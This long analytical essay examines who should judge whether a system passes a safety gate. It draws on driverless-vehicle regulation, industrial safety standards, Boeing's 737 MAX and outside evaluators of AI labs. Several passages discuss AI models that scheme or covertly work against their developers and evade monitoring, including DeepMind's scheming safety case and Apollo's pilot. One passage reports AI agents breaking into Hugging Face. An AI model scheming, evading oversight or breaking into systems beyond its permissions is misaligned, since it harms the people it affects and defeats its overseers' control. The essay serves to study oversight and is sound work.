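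Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so they would not have changed its injury statistics. They were still serious, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several workers. Outsiders can't tell from the published numbers whether the June repair helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but comparing the rates would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period. Even if the rate had fallen sharply, the cars were still entering closed lanes, and Waymo kept them on the freeways until a regulator intervened.

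The outside regulator therefore reached a stricter verdict than Waymo's own reviewers. The ban doesn't prove that the regulator estimated the risk better, and it is little evidence of how safely the company drives on city streets, where it continued to operate. But it weakens the argument that developers need no outside check because they have the most data. California stopped the cars even though Waymo had at least as much information about these incidents.

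On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final repair for it by the end of the month and kept the cars off freeways in the interim. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished installing the repair for this second problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

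The number of recalls is a poor measure of a review's quality, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't. Better measures are whether a fault got past the review and whether the repair worked. The first repair plainly wasn't enough on the freeways, and the school bus repair is still in doubt.

### What Aurora and Gatik add

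Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the structure and topics of its safety case, so readers can see which claims the company thinks it must prove and look for missing ones. If the van's published framework had no claim about roadworks, for instance, a highway engineer could point that out before launch. But the engineer couldn't judge the evidence for each claim from the framework alone.

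Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks, has a framework for assessing its safety case and uses outside assessors. Favarò and colleagues cite this approach as a commitment to validate the company's decision about safety. Assessors with access to the test records can question the evidence, including results that the company would not publish. How much their review adds depends on what they are allowed to see and whether Gatik has to wait if they disagree.

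## The view that someone outside the team must judge

Gatik chose to bring in outside assessors. On a stricter view, no team should have the final say at its own gate, however careful its procedure. This view rests on three problems, none of which requires developers to be dishonest. A reviewer who solves one may not solve the other two.

Builders have an interest in seeing their own system pass the gate. If every day of delay costs the van's maker $50,000, waiting a month for wet weather costs $1.5 million. The manager who orders the wait will miss a target this quarter, while the fault that a test in the rain might reveal may never hurt anyone. Anyone whose pay or standing depends on the launch faces the same pressure, whichever department they work in.

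Builders also tend to look for evidence that they are right. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Even with no money at stake, a student who suspected "numbers rising by two" would typically try sets that fitted the guess, like 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three rising numbers, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. An engineer who believes the van stops for pedestrians may likewise test it mostly on the kind of pedestrian she had in mind when she designed it.

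The last problem is that builders share the assumptions that hid the fault. Suppose everyone who worked on the van believes that its map marks every school entrance. They could spend a year looking hard for faults and never check the map, because nobody thinks to test it. An engineer who once caught errors in another supplier's map might ask about it on her first morning.

A different department may well solve this last problem, because its engineers didn't sit through the same design meetings. But its head may report to the chief executive who promised the launch date, in which case the department would still have an interest in the van passing. A retired engineer from the van's team has nothing to gain from the launch but probably still holds all the old assumptions. Correcting the habit of looking for confirmation may not require an outsider, since the company can tell some of its own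 staff to try to break the van and reward them for each fault they find.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how much their blind spots overlap with the team's. Suppose the team's tests miss 10% of serious faults. If the reviewer catches 90% of those, 1% of serious faults get past both. But if the team missed half of those faults because of an assumption the reviewer shares, the reviewer catches none of that half. If they still catch 90% of the rest, 5.5% of serious faults get past both.

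Even a reviewer who has never met the team is likely to miss some of the same faults. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, running each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance. The experiment studied programmers rather than reviewers, but it suggests that a reviewer with the same training and documents as the team will add less than one with different experience.

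### Degrees of independence in safety standards

Engineers have long had rules about how far a judge must stand from the work. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge whether the system will work as safely as it needs to. The minimum independence of the assessors rises with the possible harm:

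| Possible consequence | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A different person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A different person, or a different department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | A different department, or a different organisation if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | A different organisation |

The van could kill several people if it drove into a bus queue, and its learned pedestrian detector is both new and complex. On this scale it would need an assessor from a different organisation. The standard defines an organisation by its separate management and resources, so a large company may be able to set one up internally instead of hiring an outside firm.

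ISO 26262 adapts these ideas to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard from A (lowest) to D (highest) according to how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A driverless van tends to get high ratings because nobody aboard can correct its mistakes. At A, the standard doesn't call for a functional safety assessment. At B, it recommends one by someone other than the person who did the work. At C, the assessor must come from a team that reports to a different direct superior. At D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release, but can work for the same company.

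Control of the ratings would give the team a loophole, because it could avoid the assessment by rating its worst hazard A. ISO 26262 therefore requires its highest degree of independence for the review of the hazard analysis, whatever the ratings. The Navy's short list of critical technologies had the same loophole, because the people under review had chosen what the reviewers would look at.

### Checking the work again

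An assessor usually examines evidence that the team produced. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a separate group does some of the checking itself. An assessor might read the van's braking report and agree that 18 metres is short enough, while an IV&V group would hire a track, wet it and measure the stopping distance. This is much more expensive, so IV&V groups concentrate on the parts whose failure would do the most harm.

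Under IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, reviewers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. They should not have built the system, and they should form their own understanding of it, which makes them less likely to share the developer's assumptions. They should choose what to examine and report their findings without needing the developer's permission. The developer shouldn't control their budget, because it could then end an awkward inquiry by cutting their funding.

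NASA set up its IV&V centre in West Virginia in 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The centre's engineers judge the software but don't decide whether to fly. NASA's Decision Authority can accept the risk over their objection, so independent checking doesn't make the decision independent.

### Who approves a driverless car

American law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards NHTSA, the federal regulator, sets for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Its standards don't specify how well software must drive, so a company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car doesn't need federal approval of how the car drives. A van without a steering wheel may need an exemption,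 because some of the standards assume a human driver.

States add their own conditions. Arizona requires a written statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails. California requires permits for testing and commercial service, which let the state intervene, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, initially written for small production runs, requires a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety argument and tests the vehicle. Technical services are often private companies paid by the manufacturer. The manufacturer can also choose which country to apply in, so an authority or technical service that wants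 business has some reason to be accommodating.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government minister must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

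In practice, European and American regulation differ most when nobody knows the answer. If there is no evidence about how the van behaves in a flood, a European authority can withhold approval until somebody finds out, while an American regulator usually has to wait for signs of a defect. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee a better answer. An authority that never thought to test the van against a line of traffic cones would have missed the fault and approved it.

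Approval must also account for software that changes every few weeks. Under European rules, authorities do this partly by certifying the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The manufacturer must return to the authority when an update affects something the approval covers, but it can install minor updates without asking. This keeps the authority from becoming a bottleneck, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which updates are minor, and it can mistake a retrained detector for a small change.

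### Evaluators inside AI companies

A frontier AI developer decides when to release its own model, and until recently it also decided what outsiders could say about it. On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report. The review discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a reader of an older review would have needed that disclosure to know how much the company controlled.

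In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed it to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in a developer's offices with access to its internal systems. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged "employee-like access."

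Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broader of the two. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company wants outsiders to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has told its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models.

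Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far.

OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
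|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its own researchers and analysis platform, inside OpenAI |
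| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and selected tests |

METR can set its own priorities within its assigned run. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps.

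Payment for outside evaluators varies. METR took no money for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it did receive free tokens, the units in which developers sell model use. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI provides it with computing power, equipment and a workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet.

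Assessors are freer to **publish** than they used to be. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require METR to remove information in categories the two defined beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can still say how much access it had. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

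Transluce accepted a more serious restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one, but it can't publish any results about them. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the gate before internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

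Neither company has announced giving an evaluator the power to stop a release. The evaluators can investigate, object and publish, but the developer still decides. Compared with a hard gate, this arrangement improves the checking of evidence but doesn't allow anyone outside the company to refuse a release.

### Less than employee access

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors for OpenAI's pilots and the questions they will study. His main complaint is that the pilots are a retreat from Altman's September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

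Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help you find your blind spots". These conversations also matter for the problem of shared assumptions, because an evaluator who sees only documents the company selected may inherit the company's idea of what is relevant.

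OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The pilots go well beyond testing a finished model from outside, and a narrow project may answer its question better than six people with unrestricted access inside the company. But the access still isn't employee-like, and an evaluator can't investigate a problem that is outside its scope and that nobody has mentioned to it.

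### Is METR independent and strong enough?

Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Part of the case concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

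METR's funding is also less separate from AI companies than it looks. Free tokens can be worth a great deal, since they are what AI companies sell. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

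METR is also much smaller than Anthropic. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The summer assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR also lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's staff know this, and it may influence them even if nobody mentions it.

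Anthropic has answers to some of the concerns about evaluators' independence. Its definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It is discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would pay for part of the work themselves. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR's ties to Anthropic don't prevent criticism, though we can't tell from it what an evaluator with no ties would have written.

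Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Expelling METR could damage Anthropic's reputation, especially as METR could say publicly what had happened, but a company in a hurry might accept that damage. The strength of the objection about staff numbers depends on the job. Six people can investigate a few important questions properly, but they would be too few to watch everything that happens inside Anthropic or to act like a bank supervisor, the comparison Anthropic chose.

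Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing or verifying AI safety, because the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, generating new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders would then have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could check the evaluators' judgement. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which would weaken the objection about METR's friendships.

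### Secrets and scarce experts

Cotra's proposal conflicts with the developers' concern about secrets. In its summer assessment, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was able to publish its broad conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but a reader who doubts the conclusions can't examine most of the best evidence for them.

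Anthropic said that it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, because a leaked training method could speed up a less careful competitor. METR, the evaluator, also works with OpenAI, so Anthropic's contract separates the six embedded METR staff from the rest of the organization. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture, which it considers dangerous to leak and rarely relevant to risk.

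In the summer assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas its October announcement limits redactions to predefined categories. The next reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference. An evaluator could also give the complete report to a body that will keep it confidential, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's board committee. That committee is an odd choice because it belongs to the developer's own foundation. A government agency would be more independent of the developer, if it had staff who could understand the report.

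Qualified outside evaluators are hard to find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks access is of limited use without the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. Evaluators also have to test both the model and the software around it, which is expensive, because better tools can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

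The shortage of qualified assessors makes independence harder to achieve. People who understand frontier models well have often worked at the companies that build them or alongside people who do, so a strict rule against personal ties would exclude many of the best candidates. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, a compromise between expertise and independence. Developers add to the shortage when they restrict access, because nobody can learn to assess a company's internal systems without seeing any.

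The law will soon increase demand for independent audits. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them annually for large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This partly answers Gyges's objection about authority, because a developer covered by the law can't opt out of the audits. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

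An annual audit is a poor substitute for a gate at each release when developers put out new models every few months. It is better suited to checking whether a company followed its own procedures over the year. An auditor could confirm that a risk report appeared on time and that the right official signed it, but still have no agreed way to test the report's claim that the risk was low.

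## Whether outside reviewers reach a different and better verdict

An outside auditor can still have good reason to tell a company what it wants to hear. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

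Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a high reading could lose a customer. The researchers left about half of 473 plants under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more when their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

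Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

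Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result can't be due to better auditors. They could measure smoke accurately, but how honestly they reported it depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

Both halves of the trial used outside auditors, so it can't show whether outsiders judge better than a company's own staff. It also tested the changes mostly together, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the repeat checks.

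The result applies best to gates that depend on measurements. A fund could pay a randomly chosen test laboratory to measure the grocery van's stopping distance, and have a second one repeat a fifth of the tests. The result applies less well to judgments such as whether the van's hazard analysis is complete. Two honest engineers can disagree about that, so a second opinion wouldn't show whether the first was too lenient. Random assignment also requires a large pool of qualified auditors, which frontier AI doesn't have.

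### An outside reading of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders may also find problems that honest and capable builders have missed. One of the few public tests of this in AI is a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has two main steps:

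1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined each step. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with them. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the builders' tendency to look for confirmation. Each reviewer wrote down concerns alone before the group discussed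 any.

They found that the main claim was too vague to test. DeepMind's paper doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The paper also doesn't specify whether "the model" includes the tools and long-term memory it might use. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps one team with its experiments can do much less damage than one that changes the code of Search or Android. A safety case for the van would have a similar gap if it left out the top speed, because nobody could tell whether a given stopping distance was short enough.

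The reviewers' other important finding is that the first step rests on a poorly supported analogy with employees. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and infers that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the comparison. They doubt it holds, because AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can check, and share the same flaw across many copies.

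Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. It and the CrowdStrike case were also accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike still gives some reason to doubt the claim. If one careless update can do that much damage, a saboteur might only have to make a harmful change look careless, and that may not take the stealth of the most skilled humans.

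The reviewers couldn't check everything they wanted to because they didn't have DeepMind's hazard analyses, if any exist, or details of how staff would oversee the model. They had no proof that the model had performed as well as it could on the tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

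The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had written it purely as research. This makes their verdict harder to interpret, because they applied the standards for a deployment decision, and a research paper can reasonably leave more questions open. DeepMind had also identified some of the same weaknesses, and the reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about them.

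The outside reviewers reached a different verdict on the argument, but they didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Similarly, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model posed very little risk from automated research, but found the company's evidence, which included a staff survey, inadequate. When the evidence is inadequate, a project shouldn't pass a gate that requires it, even if the system is harmless. These reviews are therefore useful, but they are poor evidence that outsiders estimate the risk itself more accurately than developers do.

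Better contact with DeepMind would have answered more questions and saved time. The reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind might already have had. They say that with a closer working relationship, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far better access when it assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. The answer affects a gate because one threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and whether automation is a plausible cause.

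METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it analysed Anthropic's measurements without repeating them. Repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

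The public part of METR's case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the pace would have increased 1.9 times. The result depends heavily on how the analyst does the comparison:

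| Method | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fitted the data about equally well. It offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work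 could be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of the 80% figure is that the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

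### A factor of two, in public and in private

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was helping its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it called a figure above two "plausible". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

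The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters when a rule takes effect at 2. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might have crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

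The published estimate can't settle this, because its interval includes values well below and well above two. The baselines may also differ. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, its current pace could be twice METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold. An outside measurement doesn't help much with a gate until the developer and the reviewer agree on the baseline.

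METR's conclusions were similar to what people at Anthropic already believed. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of them matched his own. The clearest difference was between Anthropic's public wording and its private estimate, and METR made that difference public. This is useful because the public and Anthropic's competitors make decisions based on what the company tells them. But METR seems to have contributed more by reporting what insiders knew than by finding something they had missed.

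### What the redactions hid

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic redacted includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR reports no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, yet Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

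This makes it hard to rule out other explanations. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models that year, using large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic had the same one-time speedup a year later. AI coding tools were too weak to explain the change at OpenAI, so they may not explain the one at Anthropic either.

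dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published graph in several ways. One version shows a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. It appears to fit the points quite well. METR's data count against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude.

METR may have seen evidence that rules out both explanations. It had training measures and interviews that neither critic could see, and it considered causes other than AI. But a reader who finds nostalgebraist's explanation convincing can't test it against that evidence. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

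Outsiders can attempt an indirect check, as Cotra does. She assumes that a model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. She then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods. Under a standard economic formula, the pace of improvement then rises with the square root of labour:

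pace of better methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, since 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The similarity of the two numbers is weak confirmation, because different assumptions would give a very different answer and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

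### What the regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

The outside evaluator at Anthropic saw the sensitive evidence but couldn't publish it, whereas important evidence about Boeing's 737 MAX never reached the officials who needed it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets the rules, partly because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the MAX, representing the FAA while being paid by Boeing.

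The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could push its nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department inspector general's timeline of the certification and the House transportation committee's final report, both from 2020, trace much of the missing information.

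| What Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|
| In 2016 it changed MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6 | FAA flight test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't |
| In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic | Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it |
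| In 2017 it learned that an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash |

The first row shows that information can reach an agency without reaching the right people in it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found in 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function in its documents. The FAA therefore knew too little to judge independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate.

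In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That admission stands, although a jury acquitted one of the two the following year.

Other evidence was missing because nobody had produced it. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. A reviewer with all of Boeing's files wouldn't have found a test with those alarms, so somebody had to question the assumption and ask for one.

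The Boeing employees who represented the FAA weren't well placed to insist. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. Even a small share would be worrying if it included the people checking the flight controls.

Delegation doesn't fully explain the crashes. The FAA used the same system for other aircraft with good safety records, and a case chosen because it ended in disaster can't show how often delegation fails. The FAA also made a serious mistake once it had better information. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash came three months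 later.

### When outside review adds truth

These cases suggest that reviewers' access has to include the power to ask for new evidence. METR analysed records that Anthropic had already produced. It had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped that check partway through. METR told readers that the check hadn't happened. A reviewer who doubts the van's rain tests should be able to choose a wet day and run them again.

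Reviewers need expertise to know what to ask for. Barrett's team found substantial gaps in a published paper with almost no help from its authors, probably because several members knew how other industries build safety cases. Some of the others had never worked on safety cases before, so not everyone on a review team needs that experience.

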